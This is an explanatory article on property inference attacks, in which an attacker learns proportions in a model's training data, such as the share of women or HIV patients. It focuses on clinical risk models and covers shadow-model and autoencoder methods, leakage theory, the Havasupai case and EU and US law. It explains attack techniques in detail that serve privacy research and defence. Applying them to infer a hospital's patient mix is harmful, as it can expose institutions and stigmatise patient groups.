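# Property inference attacks: how a trained model reveals the make-up of its training data, and why that matters for patient data

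## What property inference attacks are and how they work

A property inference attack is an attempt to learn a statistical fact about a machine learning model's training data by examining the model instead of the data. The fact is usually a proportion, called the *property ratio*, such as the share of training records that belong to women or to patients with HIV. Many researchers call the same attack "distribution inference". The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists both names in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and describes the attacker's target as global information about the training data.

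*Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (Naidu, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that trains a model to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model takes in facts from a patient's record and outputs a risk score. Its parameters are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and the training algorithm adjusts them until the scores agree as closely as possible with what happened to past patients. The hospital then lets outsiders use the model, which it can do without showing anyone the records.

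One of those outsiders is an insurance company. It runs its own test patients through the model and compares the accuracy of the scores across age and race groups. Without obtaining any of the hospital's patient records, the insurer learns from the pattern whether the hospital trained the model mostly on intensive care patients, who are older and sicker, or on emergency department patients, who are younger and more diverse. Naidu worries that the insurer would then use this knowledge to discriminate in whom it covers and at what price.

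### How it differs from membership and attribute inference

Two better-known attacks target individuals. In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in the training data. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey that puts the various attacks into one formal framework, gives a clinical example. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with some infectious disease, anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns that the neighbour was infected. In attribute inference, the attacker tries to learn a hidden attribute of a particular person. For example, an attacker who knows a patient's age, sex and postcode might use the model to infer the diagnosis.

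Property inference does not target a particular person. The terminology is inconsistent, and Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, point out that some earlier papers called property inference "attribute inference". *QuanText* (2026), a paper on sharing text data, makes the usual distinction between inferring demographic or class proportions of the whole dataset (property inference) and inferring attributes of individual records (attribute inference).

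The distinction matters for defence because, as Salem and colleagues proved, a model can resist membership inference and still be highly vulnerable to property inference, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose, for example, that a model outputs only the rate of some illness among 10,000 patients. Removing any one patient changes that rate by at most about 0.01 percentage points, so the rate gives almost no clue about who was in the data, but it may still reveal the make-up of the group.

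An attacker can use the result of one attack to improve another. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) first inferred how an attribute was distributed in a model's training data, then used the answer to build a balanced training set for an attribute inference attack. On an image classifier, this raised the accuracy of attribute inference from 50% to 89%. The same approach raised the accuracy of membership inference only from 63% to 67%.

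### What the attacker needs

An attacker with *white-box* access can read the model's parameters, as when a hospital publishes its model or a manufacturer ships it inside a device. An attacker with *black-box* access can only send inputs and see outputs, as when the model runs on the owner's server. Some black-box services return a probability for every possible answer and others return only the top answer, and the owner can cap the number of queries. Salem and colleagues add that an attacker can turn black-box access into white-box access by stealing the model, that is, by reconstructing it from its outputs.

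A "black-box" attacker may also know more than the label suggests. Liu and colleagues note that much of the black-box literature lets the attacker know the model's architecture, meaning its type and layout. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) use the more accurate term "grey-box" for an attacker who can only query the model but knows how the owner trained it and on how many records.

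Most attacks also require *auxiliary data*, records the attacker already holds that resemble the training data. For a hospital model, these could come from another hospital or a public research dataset. Much of the evidence is weak on how closely these records must resemble the training data. In the grey-box experiments of Huang and colleagues, the attacker's records differ from the owner's only in how common the target property is. Women's records look the same in both datasets, and so do men's, whereas records from two real hospitals would differ in many other ways.

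### The shadow-model recipe

Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) published the first property inference attack, against a speech recogniser and a classifier of internet traffic, in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*. In one of their examples, an attacker wants to know whether a medical diagnostic model's training set had equal numbers of men and women. Most later attacks follow the method they set out.

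1. **Choose candidate ratios.** The attacker decides what to test, for instance 50% women against 80% women.
2. **Train shadow models.** From the auxiliary data the attacker draws many training sets, half of them with 50% women and half with 80%, and trains a model on each, imitating the owner's method as closely as possible. These are the *shadow models*. The attacker knows the ratio behind every one of them.
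3. **Extract features.** The attacker turns each shadow model into a list of numbers. With white-box access the list can consist of the parameters. With black-box access it consists of the model's outputs on a fixed set of queries.
4. **Train a meta-classifier.** This is another model, whose inputs are the lists from step 3 and whose output is a guess at the ratio.
5. **Apply it to the target.** The attacker extracts the same kind of list from the hospital's model and feeds it to the meta-classifier.

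The attack is ordinary supervised learning in which each training example is a whole model. Step 3 takes the most ingenuity. In a neural network, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the order of the network's parameters but not its behaviour. A simple meta-classifier therefore struggles with large networks. Ganju and colleagues avoided this problem in 2018 with a meta-classifier that ignores the order of the neurons. For language models, Huang and colleagues used a different kind of feature, the share of generated texts that contain certain keywords. They also trained shadow models at several ratios instead of two, which lets the meta-model estimate the ratio directly.

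Step 2 takes the most computing. In *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021), a shorter version of Suri and Evans's work, the attacker trained 1,000 models for each candidate ratio. That is feasible for small models but daunting for large ones, though the computing required is falling. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) compared 32 separate shadow models per ratio, which took 12.8 hours to train, with a pool of models that share components, which took 0.9 hours. The two methods were about equally accurate at telling 5% from 15% for a racial group in census data, at 86% and 84%. Both failed to tell 30% from 50% for sex, at 51% and 52%, which is barely better than guessing, so faster training does not help when the ratio has too little effect on the model.

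The high accuracies in the early literature also deserve some suspicion. Ganju and colleagues reported 97% accuracy at telling census models trained on 38% women from models trained on 65% women. Suri and Evans reproduced that figure in the original set-up, but accuracy dropped to 62% when the attacker and owner held different records and the datasets under both ratios had the same size and mix of labels. Much of the original success seems to have come from something other than the ratio. On this stricter test, the meta-classifier did no better than a far simpler method, which only checks whether the model's accuracy on certain data passes a threshold and was right 63% of the time. The meta-classifier still reached 99% accuracy under the strict conditions when the ratios were further apart, with no white people in one dataset and 87% white people in the other.

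### The attack as a game

Results like these are hard to compare without a shared definition of success. Suri and Evans defined the attack as a game between a trainer and an attacker, an approach borrowed from cryptography. Let *D* be a public distribution of records, such as those of hospital patients in general, and let *G*₀ and *G*₁ be two ways of altering it. For example, *G*₀(*D*) might be the same population reweighted to 50% women, and *G*₁(*D*) the same population reweighted to 80%. Both players know *D*, *G*₀ and *G*₁. The game runs as follows.

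1. The trainer secretly flips a fair coin, with result *b* = 0 or *b* = 1.
2. The trainer draws a training set from *G*₀(*D*) if *b* = 0 and from *G*₁(*D*) if *b* = 1.
3. The trainer trains a model *M* on this set and gives the attacker access to it.
4. The attacker studies *M* and announces a guess at *b*.

The attacker's *advantage* is the difference that the coin makes to the guess:

Adv = | Pr[guess is 1 when *b* = 1] − Pr[guess is 1 when *b* = 0] |

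An attacker who ignores the model guesses 1 equally often in both cases and so has an advantage of 0, while a perfect attacker has an advantage of 1. Many papers instead report *distinguishing accuracy*, the share of games the attacker wins. For an attacker who does at least as well as chance, advantage is twice the accuracy minus one, so 75% accuracy means an advantage of 0.5, and the 62% in the stricter census test means 0.24. Suri and Evans also convert accuracy into the number of records an attacker would need to draw directly from the training distribution to learn as much.

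In this game, the attacker tries to infer the distribution the records were drawn from, not the records themselves. Suri and Evans consider this the key difference from attacks on individuals. A training set drawn from a half-female distribution may contain 49% or 51% women, and Huang and colleagues instead define the target as that actual share. With thousands of records, the two numbers are nearly equal, so the choice of definition makes little practical difference.

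A more serious limitation is that the attacker knows both candidate ratios in advance. Suri and Evans respond that the attacker only needs hypotheses worth testing, not knowledge of how the owner collected the data. That is partly fair, but a real insurer has no guarantee that the true ratio is either 50% or 80%, and choosing between two well-separated options is much easier than estimating a ratio without being given candidates. *Distribution inference risks* (Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues, 2022) extends the game to this harder case by letting the ratio be anything between 0 and 1. The attacker's score is the reduction in average error compared with the best guess that ignores the model. If every ratio is equally likely, that guess is one half, which is off by 0.25 on average.

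When one of the two candidate proportions is zero, the attacker tries to infer whether the property occurs in the data at all, for example whether a clinic has any HIV patients. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) describes this "property existence" question as a special case of the two-candidate game.

### A toy example

If the model is simple enough, the whole attack is one line of arithmetic. Suppose a hospital deletes the sex column from its records and trains a model to predict an illness from a single symptom. The symptom is equally common in women and men, but among people who have it, 10% of the women and 30% of the men are ill.

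For a patient with the symptom, the best such a model can do is to output the rate of illness among all training patients who had it. If half the training patients were women, that rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%. If 80% were women, it is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. In general, with a share *w* of women in the training data, the prediction is

*p* = 0.30 − 0.20*w*, and therefore *w* = (0.30 − *p*) / 0.20.

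An attacker who knows the 10% and the 30%, perhaps from published studies, sends one query and solves for *w*. An attacker who doesn't know them but has suitable patient records can use those records to train shadow models instead. Shadow models trained on data that is 50% women will predict about 20%, and those trained on data that is 80% women will predict about 14%, so the meta-classifier is simply a cut-off at 17%.

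In this example, deleting the sex column causes the ratio to leak. Had the hospital kept the column, an ideal model would predict 10% for women and 30% for men whatever the ratio. Hartmann and colleagues prove more generally that if two candidate datasets differ only in how common a property is, the ideal predictions are identical when the property is one of the model's inputs but can differ when it is not. With medical images the property is usually not an input, since an X-ray consists of pixels and has no sex column. Even when there is a column, keeping it is not a reliable defence, because real models fall short of the ideal and leak in other ways.

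Two simplifications make the toy attack look easier than a real one would be. First, it assumes the symptom is equally common in women and men. If the symptom were twice as common in women, two thirds of the symptomatic patients in a half-female dataset would be women, the model would predict about 17%, and the attacker would have to correct for the imbalance. Second, it assumes a large dataset. With only 100 symptomatic patients in the training data, the rate of illness among them would vary by about four percentage points by chance. An attacker using the 17% cut-off would then be right roughly 79% of the time, an advantage of 0.58. With 10,000 symptomatic patients, the variation would be less than half a point, and the attacker would almost never be wrong.

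### Three sources of leakage

The toy model leaks because it has learned its task correctly. Hartmann and colleagues give this as one of three reasons why models leak their training distribution, and they constructed an example of each using linear regression, which fits a straight line to data.

**The learned link between features and label.** Every predictive model is trained to estimate the expected label for given features, E[*Y*|*X*]. If this value differs between the two candidate distributions, for example 20% in one and 14% in the other, a model that learns it well necessarily reveals which distribution its training data came from. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of a shop that uses the time of year to predict who will buy a surfboard. If the predictions peak in June, the customers live in the northern hemisphere.

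A model can reveal the make-up of its training data if it has a **wrong inductive bias**, which is a false assumption built into the model or the training method. The model then can't match the true relation everywhere, so its fit depends on where the training data lie. Suppose the true relation is *y* = *x* + 1 in every hospital, but the designer has forced the fitted line to pass through zero. If the patients in the training data have *x* near 1, their *y* is near 2 and the fitted slope is near 2. If they have *x* near 2, their *y* is near 3 and the slope is near 1.5. The slope therefore reveals which patients the hospital had, even though the relation between *x* and *y* is the same in both datasets.

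Even when a model has the right form and the relation it learns holds everywhere, its estimates are slightly off because it was trained on a limited number of examples. In linear regression, the variance of the estimated slope is σ²/(*n s*²), where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, *n* is the number of records and *s*² is the variance of the feature. A hospital whose patients vary more on that feature therefore gets a more precise estimate. An unusually extreme slope is weak evidence that the patient group was narrow, and this evidence gets weaker as *n* grows.

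Hartmann and colleagues tested whether working attacks exploit all three sources of leakage. They generated artificial data that isolated one source at a time, and in each experiment attacked 1,024 small neural networks with both a white-box and a black-box meta-classifier. The attacks exploited every source. Models that fitted their data better were easier to attack when the link between features and label differed between the candidates, but mostly harder to attack when the source was wrong inductive bias, which the researchers imitated by stopping the training early. When the source was finite data, increasing the training set from 512 to 2,048 records made the ratio harder to estimate, though the white-box attack still chose correctly every time in the easier version with two candidates.

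A hospital can reduce the leakage that comes from error by collecting more records or choosing a better model, and both steps also improve the predictions. But they increase the leakage that comes from the learned link. Hartmann and colleagues describe a "no-free-lunch" situation for this second kind of leakage, because removing it also removes something the model got right. They propose training models to rely only on causes of the label, which helps when the candidates differ in other features. The experiments used only artificial data, so they show that each source can leak but not how much each contributes in a real clinical model. Hartmann and colleagues expect wrong bias and finite data in almost any real dataset, but whether the learned link differs depends on the property and the inputs.

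### Which inferences count as attacks

If models leak because they learn well, the leak is not obviously a fault. Suri and Evans concede that these attacks are "difficult to distinguish from the intrinsic purpose of statistical machine learning", which is to capture facts about a distribution. A sepsis model that revealed nothing about how sepsis relates to age would be useless. Ateniese and colleagues had already called the leakage "inherent to learning", though they were considering a company that wants to find out what makes a competitor's product better, not privacy.

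Whether inferring a property counts as an attack usually depends on what the owner intended to reveal. NIST refers to confidential information that is "not intended to be released", and Huang and colleagues to properties that the data owner does not intend to disclose. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) similarly defines the target as a property that the model's producer did not intend to share. On this view, using a hospital's sepsis model to learn that the hospital treats few emergency patients is an attack, but using it to learn that older patients are at higher risk is not, because the hospital released the model to convey that.

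Huang and colleagues add that it would be pessimistic to try to prevent leakage of a property that is tied to what the model learns, but that the properties people worry about are often unrelated to the task. This is less reassuring in medicine, where sex, age and other diagnoses are sensitive and also predict illness. In the toy example, the factor of 0.20 in front of *w* is the gap between men's and women's rates of illness. If the rates had been equal, the query would have revealed nothing. At least through the learned link, a model leaks most about the properties most relevant to its task.

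Defining attacks by intention also means that the same computation can be an attack or a service. Salem and colleagues mention that auditors could use property inference to check whether a developer's training data under-represents some group. And if a hospital publishes the sex ratio of its training data alongside the model, an outsider who infers that ratio learns nothing the hospital was hiding. The game of Suri and Evans measures only how well an attacker can tell *G*₀ from *G*₁, so whoever applies it to a hospital's model must first decide which differences between patient populations the hospital has reason to hide.

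## Why aggregate facts about patients can be sensitive

Hospitals publish many figures about their patients without harming anyone, but they prefer to keep others confidential. Huang and colleagues write that an aggregate may need to stay confidential because it reveals business information or because it is sensitive in itself. Their example of the second is a hospital that treats many people with HIV and avoids disclosing this for fear of stigma. An aggregate can also help an attacker who later targets an individual patient. The first harm falls on the institution that owns the data, the second on a group of people, and the third on a single patient.

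### Who would want the figures

In Naidu's sepsis example, an insurer could use the cohort behind the model as a clue to how ill, and how expensive, the hospital's patients are, because sepsis is more common in intensive care than in the emergency department. The example does not explain how the insurer would use the cohort to set premiums. The insurer learns nothing about any one customer, but it could charge more to everyone who relies on that hospital, or refuse them cover, so the harm is mainly to a group.

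Competitors would want similar facts for commercial reasons. In another of Naidu's examples, a rival queries an online sports shop's recommendation model to learn whether it has many young customers. Huang and colleagues imagine a customer-service model that reveals that the company mostly serves people on low incomes. A private clinic's model could likewise reveal to competitors that most of its patients come for one profitable procedure.

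A journalist might use property inference to show that a company trained a diagnostic model almost entirely on white patients but sells it as suitable for everyone. Publishing that would probably do patients more good than harm. Domingo-Ferrer considers property inference more relevant to audits of this kind than to privacy. But someone who wanted to turn people against a minority could use the same technique to show that the minority accounts for most of a clinic's HIV patients.

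All these cases, including the HIV and sepsis examples, are hypothetical. Huang and colleagues attacked language models that they had fine-tuned themselves. Naidu's experiments used data on income, criminal justice, credit, faces, biographies and law students, but no medical data. Neither paper describes an attack on a model that a hospital was using.

### Harm to a group: the Havasupai samples

A dispute involving blood samples and researchers at Arizona State University provides better evidence that aggregate findings can hurt a group. Nobody attacked a model in that case; the researchers had the samples in their own laboratory.

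The Havasupai, a tribe living at the base of the Grand Canyon, had about 650 registered members in 2010. According to *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*, the tribal council gave researchers permission in May 1990 to look for a genetic link to diabetes, which was widespread in the tribe. The researchers took blood from about 100 members that June and from about 130 between 1991 and 1994. The consent forms mentioned "behavioral/medical disorders", but the researchers spoke to members only about diabetes. They found no genetic link and went on to study schizophrenia and inbreeding. The geneticist responsible has said she had permission for wider research, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010).

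The tribe objected to the subjects of the research as well as to the lack of consent. *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* reports that mental illness carried a heavy stigma among the Havasupai, and that members said they would have refused to take part in research on it. A student also used the DNA in a thesis which argued that the tribe's ancestors had come from Asia. This mattered because, according to The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon*, the tribe's sovereignty and its claim to be the canyon's guardian rest on its traditional teaching that it originated there. These findings could harm the tribe without anyone learning a particular member's genes or diagnosis, and they affected members who had never given blood.

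The tribe sued in 2004. Its complaint included an invasion of "the cultural and religious privacy of the Havasupai tribe", as quoted in Phoenix New Times' *Havasupai Tribe Win Nice Settlement From ASU In Scandalous Blood-Sample Case*. The first court dismissed the claims because the plaintiffs had not followed Arizona's rules on giving notice of a claim, but the Arizona Court of Appeals revived the case in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008). In April 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe, according to Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*. The university also apologised, and the settlement included the return of the samples, according to a joint press release by the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010). The case set no legal precedent, and no court ruled on the complaint's idea that a whole people can have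 privacy.

Much of the anger concerned consent, and the members would have had a grievance even if the later studies had found nothing, so the settlement can't be attributed entirely to the aggregate findings. The tribe was also named in the findings. An inferred property ratio can stigmatise a group only if people can tell which group it describes, so the closest parallel would be a model from a clinic that openly serves one small community.

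### Help for attacks on individuals

An aggregate can also change what an outsider believes about one person. Suppose that 0.5% of the adults in a city have HIV, and that an attacker infers from a clinic's model that 30% of the patients in its training data do. Suppose too that the attacker is confident to degree *q* that a neighbour is among those patients, perhaps after a membership inference attack. If the neighbour has only the citywide risk when not in the data, the attacker's estimate that the neighbour has HIV is

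*q* × 30% + (1 − *q*) × 0.5%.

With *q* = 1 the estimate is 30%, and with *q* = 0.5 it is still about 15%, which is thirty times the rate in the city. A prejudiced employer or landlord may act on either figure, even though neither is proof.

For this calculation, the attacker needs the ratio to know what being a patient implies about the neighbour, and some evidence of membership to apply the ratio to the neighbour. The attribute inference experiment by Liu and colleagues is stronger evidence that aggregates can help an attacker, although it did not involve patient records.

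Aggregate statistics alone can sometimes reveal that a person took part in a study. In *Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Scheibner, Raisaro and colleagues (2021) describe an attacker who already has a person's record and compares it with statistics from a study and from the general population. The more the record resembles the study's statistics, the more likely it is that the person took part. The comparison requires many statistics, so a single property ratio would be of little use. A count can also be so low, for instance for a rare disease, that it points to an identifiable patient. For such reasons, Scheibner and colleagues warn that aggregate data could legally count as personal data.

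### What the law protects

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. Its recitals, which explain the intention behind the binding articles, leave most aggregates outside that protection. Under recital 26, which ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals* reproduces, the principles of data protection should "not apply to anonymous information". Recital 162 describes the result of processing for statistical purposes as "not personal data, but aggregate data". The UK Statistics Authority's *Guidance on the Safeguards of Statistical Processing* (2018) quotes the accompanying condition that nobody may use the result to support decisions about a particular person. An insurer who used an inferred ratio to set a named customer's premium could hardly call that a statistical purpose. The condition would be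 harder to apply if the insurer used the ratio to avoid a whole district.

The EU is now revising the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that data should not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. In the press release on their joint opinion, two supervisory bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPB and EDPS, 2026), urged legislators to reject the change, which they thought would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed with them in October 2026 and want to keep the existing definition. The member states would add wording on when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy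 concerns* (2026). A working paper from the Council of the European Union describes a new Article 29a that would turn part of recital 26 into binding law. When the member states settled their position, the European Parliament had yet to agree its own. The dispute is about when data identify an individual, so neither outcome would bring a ratio over thousands of patients under the GDPR.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) addressed whether trained models can be anonymous in its Opinion 28/2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of obtaining personal data about the people in the training set, whether by direct extraction or through queries. The opinion lists attacks that a developer might test for, including membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction of records. These all target individuals,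 and a model that leaked only a property ratio could pass the test. In July 2026, the EDPB (2026) published general guidelines on anonymisation, which include a flowchart for the technical analysis.

American law has a similar gap. The privacy rule under HIPAA, the 1996 federal health insurance act, covers health information that identifies a patient or could reasonably be used to identify one. A hospital can take data outside the rule by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small, or by removing 18 kinds of identifier. The second method gives small groups some protection, because the hospital may keep the first three digits of a patient's ZIP code only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 inhabitants. But a bare ratio contains none of the 18 identifiers, and the rule has no equivalent protection for a group's reputation.

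The European Health Data Space regulation of 2025 comes closer to recognising harm to groups. It sets up a system for researchers and companies to apply to use health records, and it treats anonymous statistics as a safe way to answer their requests. It also forbids them from using the data to make decisions that harm "a group of natural persons", and expressly mentions exclusion from insurance and changes to premiums. Most of the rules on such secondary use apply only from March 2029. They bind people who obtain data through the system, so they probably would not cover an insurer who only queries a hospital's model.

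The hospital's own commercial interest falls under trade-secret law. Under the EU's 2016 directive, a patient mix could qualify as a trade secret if it has commercial value because it is secret and the hospital takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. But the directive allows people to discover a secret by studying or testing a product that they lawfully possess, or that is publicly available, unless they have a legal duty not to. US federal law also permits reverse engineering. A competitor who runs a property inference attack on a published model may therefore be acting lawfully. A hospital can license the model on terms that forbid attempts to infer facts about the training data, but those terms bind only people who agreed to them. Trade-secret law does little for the patients, because the right to enforce the secret belongs to the hospital.

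### The case that the risk is small

NIST's 2025 taxonomy classes property inference as a privacy attack, alongside membership inference, data reconstruction and model extraction, but Domingo-Ferrer doubts that it poses much of a privacy risk. Research on database privacy has long recognised two kinds of disclosure. In identity disclosure, an attacker links a record to the person it describes. In attribute disclosure, an attacker determines a confidential fact about a target "with great precision". He argues that property inference does neither, because it reveals a general fact about a dataset. His examples, from the attack literature, are whether a classifier's training data included Google traffic, whether training images were noisy, and whether an image generator had learned mainly from pictures of white men. He thinks such a leak may embarrass the model's producer but can hardly expose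 any of the individuals in the data.

Domingo-Ferrer also doesn't think that an attacker who wants someone's diagnosis would start with property inference. The obvious method is to run a membership inference attack for each possible diagnosis and see which version of the person's record was in the training data. He considers these attacks weak too. Unless the training data cover an entire population, a match may belong to someone else with the same age, sex and postcode, so the target can plausibly deny being in the data. He also warns that differential privacy, a defence that limits how much any one record can affect a model, can reduce accuracy by ten percentage points or more at settings that give meaningful protection. If the threat is negligible, a hospital that uses this defence makes its model worse for patients without any benefit.

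This is convincing as a claim about individuals in large, varied datasets. If 6% of a hospital's 10,000 training patients have HIV, an attacker who learns that percentage does not know which 600 patients they are. His complaint that EU rules treat releasing a model like releasing its data applies less here, because the recitals and the board's opinion already leave most aggregates unrestricted.

The argument does not rule out harm to groups, because its definition of harm covers only what an attacker learns about a particular person. The Havasupai findings would have been harmless by that definition, yet the tribe suffered from them. Noise and Google traffic are also unusually harmless examples; the share of HIV patients at a named clinic would have been a harder one. There is hardly any disagreement about commercial confidentiality. Domingo-Ferrer concedes that the producer may be embarrassed,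 and Huang and colleagues distinguish this kind of confidentiality from individual privacy.

His own reasoning suggests that property inference could help with later attacks against individuals. He accepts that membership in the training set reveals a diagnosis when everyone in the set shares it, even if the data contain no column for it. An attacker first has to know that everyone has the disease, and property inference is one way to find out. The attacker must then establish membership. His doubts about the attacks apply to this step, but they are weaker when the attacker saw the neighbour walk into the clinic.

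Domingo-Ferrer makes one exception, for federated learning, in which participants train a model together and share only their changes to it. If one participant is a smartphone that holds its owner's health measurements, a property of that dataset is a fact about the owner. Much the same is true of a participant with data on only a few people. A large dataset can be just as revealing when the proportion of people with some attribute is extreme. If an attacker infers that every patient in a clinic's training data has HIV, and knows that a particular person is in that data, the attacker learns that this person has HIV, however many patients the clinic treated.

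## Clinical risk models whose weights are shared

A hospital can share a risk model by sending other hospitals the model's weights, the numbers by which a neural network multiplies its inputs. The other hospitals can then run the model on their own computers without receiving any patient records. But anyone who has the file has white-box access and can examine the weights for information about the patients whose data trained the model. Researchers have tried this on small models for heart disease, sepsis and diabetes, using ideas from earlier attacks on models for speech recognition and internet traffic.

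### Accents and Google traffic

Ateniese and colleagues, who published the first attack, asked whether a competitor could learn whose voices a company had used to train its speech recogniser. They had no legal permission to attack a commercial product, so they trained their own recognisers on public recordings with open-source software. The attacker had to determine whether all the speakers in the training data had spoken Indian English.

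Each recogniser contained a hidden Markov model for every phoneme, or basic speech sound. The model represents the phoneme as a sequence of unobserved states and stores statistics about the sounds each state produces. The attackers took 25 means and 25 variances per phoneme. Training fits these numbers to the speakers' voices, so an accent shifts them even though the software is given no information about accents. The 50 numbers formed one row of data for the meta-classifier, a decision tree, which classifies a row through a series of tests on single numbers. The second variance was among the most useful, since its typical value differed clearly between the two kinds of recogniser.

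The tree correctly labelled 220 of 242 rows from Indian-English recognisers and 702 of 774 rows from the others (91% overall). When Ateniese and colleagues kept only the five phonemes that differed most between the accents, the tree labelled 306 of 314 rows correctly (97%) and shrank from 811 nodes to 21. These percentages are for individual phonemes, not whole recognisers. An attacker with a complete recogniser could take the majority result across its phonemes, which would probably be more reliable.

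The second target was a support vector machine that separated web traffic from look-ups of website addresses. The attackers trained 70 of these, half on data in which all the web traffic went to Google's search engine and half on data in which none of it did. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two classes and stores the training records closest to it. The meta-classifier examined these records and was right about 95% of the time on whether a record came from a model trained on Google traffic. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the stored records are actual training data. A hospital that published a support vector machine for diagnosing cancer would be publishing some of its patients' measurements, which is a worse leak than revealing the overall make-up of its training data.

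Each property was either wholly present in the training data or wholly absent. Ateniese and colleagues conceded that they used "strongly biased training sets" and that nobody was likely to sell the resulting classifiers. They also argued that differential privacy would not stop the attack.

### Why neural networks were harder

The means and variances of a phoneme always come in the same order, so the tree can ask about the second variance and know what it is getting. The weights of a neural network have no such fixed order. Suppose a tiny network takes in a patient's age and blood pressure and has two neurons in its middle layer. Neuron A has input weights 2 and −1, and the network multiplies its output by 0.5. Neuron B has input weights 0.3 and 4, and the network multiplies its output by −1. The file might list the weights as

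A first: 2, −1, 0.3, 4, then 0.5, −1

or as

B first: 0.3, 4, 2, −1, then −1, 0.5.

Two weight files that differ only in the order of the neurons within a layer give the same risk for every patient, because the network adds up the neurons' contributions. A layer of 16 neurons has 16! = 16 × 15 × … × 1 possible orders, about 21 trillion. A network with layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons, a common size in this literature, has 32! × 16! × 8! possible orders, or roughly 2 × 10⁵³.

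The order of the neurons after training depends largely on the random starting weights. A neuron that reveals the share of women may be third in one shadow model and eleventh in the next. A meta-classifier that reads the neurons in their raw order would have to learn to recognise that neuron in every position, which would require far more shadow models than an attacker can train.

Ganju and colleagues offered two remedies in 2018. In the first, the attacker adds up each neuron's weights, sorts the neurons in a layer from the largest sum to the smallest, and rearranges the next layer to match. In the example, B has a sum of 4.3 and A has a sum of 1, so B always comes first. This method is simple, but two neurons with nearly equal sums can switch order after a slight change in training.

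The second remedy avoids order altogether by treating each layer as a set. A small network φ converts the weights of one neuron into a short list of numbers. The attacker applies φ to every neuron in the layer and adds up the results, and since a sum is the same in any order, so is the outcome:

*L*ₜ = φₜ(neuron 1) + φₜ(neuron 2) + …

From the second layer onwards, φ also receives the results for the previous layer, because a neuron's weights mean little unless one knows what its inputs compute. A final network ρ then takes the sums *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on for all the layers and outputs a guess about the property. *Property Inference Attacks with Fully-Connected Neural Networks* (Berthold, 2025) uses a version that reduces each layer to eight numbers, so a network with four layers of weights becomes a list of 32. The survey *Inference Attacks* (2024) notes that the meta-classifier also needs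 fewer parameters.

Both remedies made the attack much more accurate. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), another survey, reports that Ganju and colleagues tested them on census records, handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and measurements of computer hardware. Accuracy with the raw list was between 55% and 77% in most experiments. Sorting always did better, and the set-based method reached 85% to 100%. Ganju also tried representing the network as a graph in a master's thesis on the same attack, *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs* (2018), but sets worked best there too.

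The thesis mentions disease detectors that might reveal patients' genetic markers, but none of these tests used medical data. The upper end of the range also needs caution because the set-based method did far worse on census models in a stricter test by Suri and Evans. Attackers who can only query a model sometimes do better than those who read its weights.

### An autoencoder attack on health data

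Bukhari, Iqbal and colleagues, in *A Representation Learning Induced Property Inference Attack on Machine Learning Models*, turned to health records. They attacked three kinds of clinical model, all of them small neural networks that they had trained themselves:

- The first estimates a person's risk of coronary heart disease over ten years, from data collected in the Framingham heart study.
- The second predicts whether a sepsis patient will be alive about nine days after a hospital stay. It uses only age, sex and the number of sepsis episodes, and its data cover 110,204 admissions in Norway in 2011 and 2012.
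- The third is based on diabetes health indicators from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), such as high blood pressure and smoking.

The attack used an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its own input, instead of a meta-classifier that compares two groups of shadow models. An encoder compresses the input into a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the input from it as closely as it can. The code is too short to hold everything, so the network has to rely on regularities in its training examples. An autoencoder trained on photographs of faces will therefore reconstruct a new face well and a car badly.

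Bukhari and colleagues used the *variational* kind. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range:

*z* = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises codes whose distribution differs from the standard normal. As a result, similar inputs tend to get similar codes, and the decoder can handle small variations.

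In this attack the inputs are the weights of whole models. For each dataset, the attacker trains 4,000 shadow models, all on data with the target property, for instance 80% women, and trains the autoencoder on their weights. Then the attacker feeds in the weights *M* of the hospital's model, obtains a reconstruction *M̂*, and computes the error

*E* = ‖*M* − *M̂*‖².

A low *E* means that the model resembles the shadow models, so the attacker concludes that its training data had the property. If *E* is above a threshold, the attacker concludes that the data lacked it. The threshold depends on the false-positive rate the attacker will accept. At a rate of 10%, 10% of the shadow models would exceed the threshold even though their data have the property.

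| Model | Target property | Accuracy at 10% false positives | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 80% of patients with total cholesterol above 240 mg/dL | 86.5% | 82.5% | 71.4% |
| Sepsis | 85% women | 65.4% | 65.0% | 65.1% |
| Diabetes | 80% women | 94.3% | 95.8% | 89.3% |

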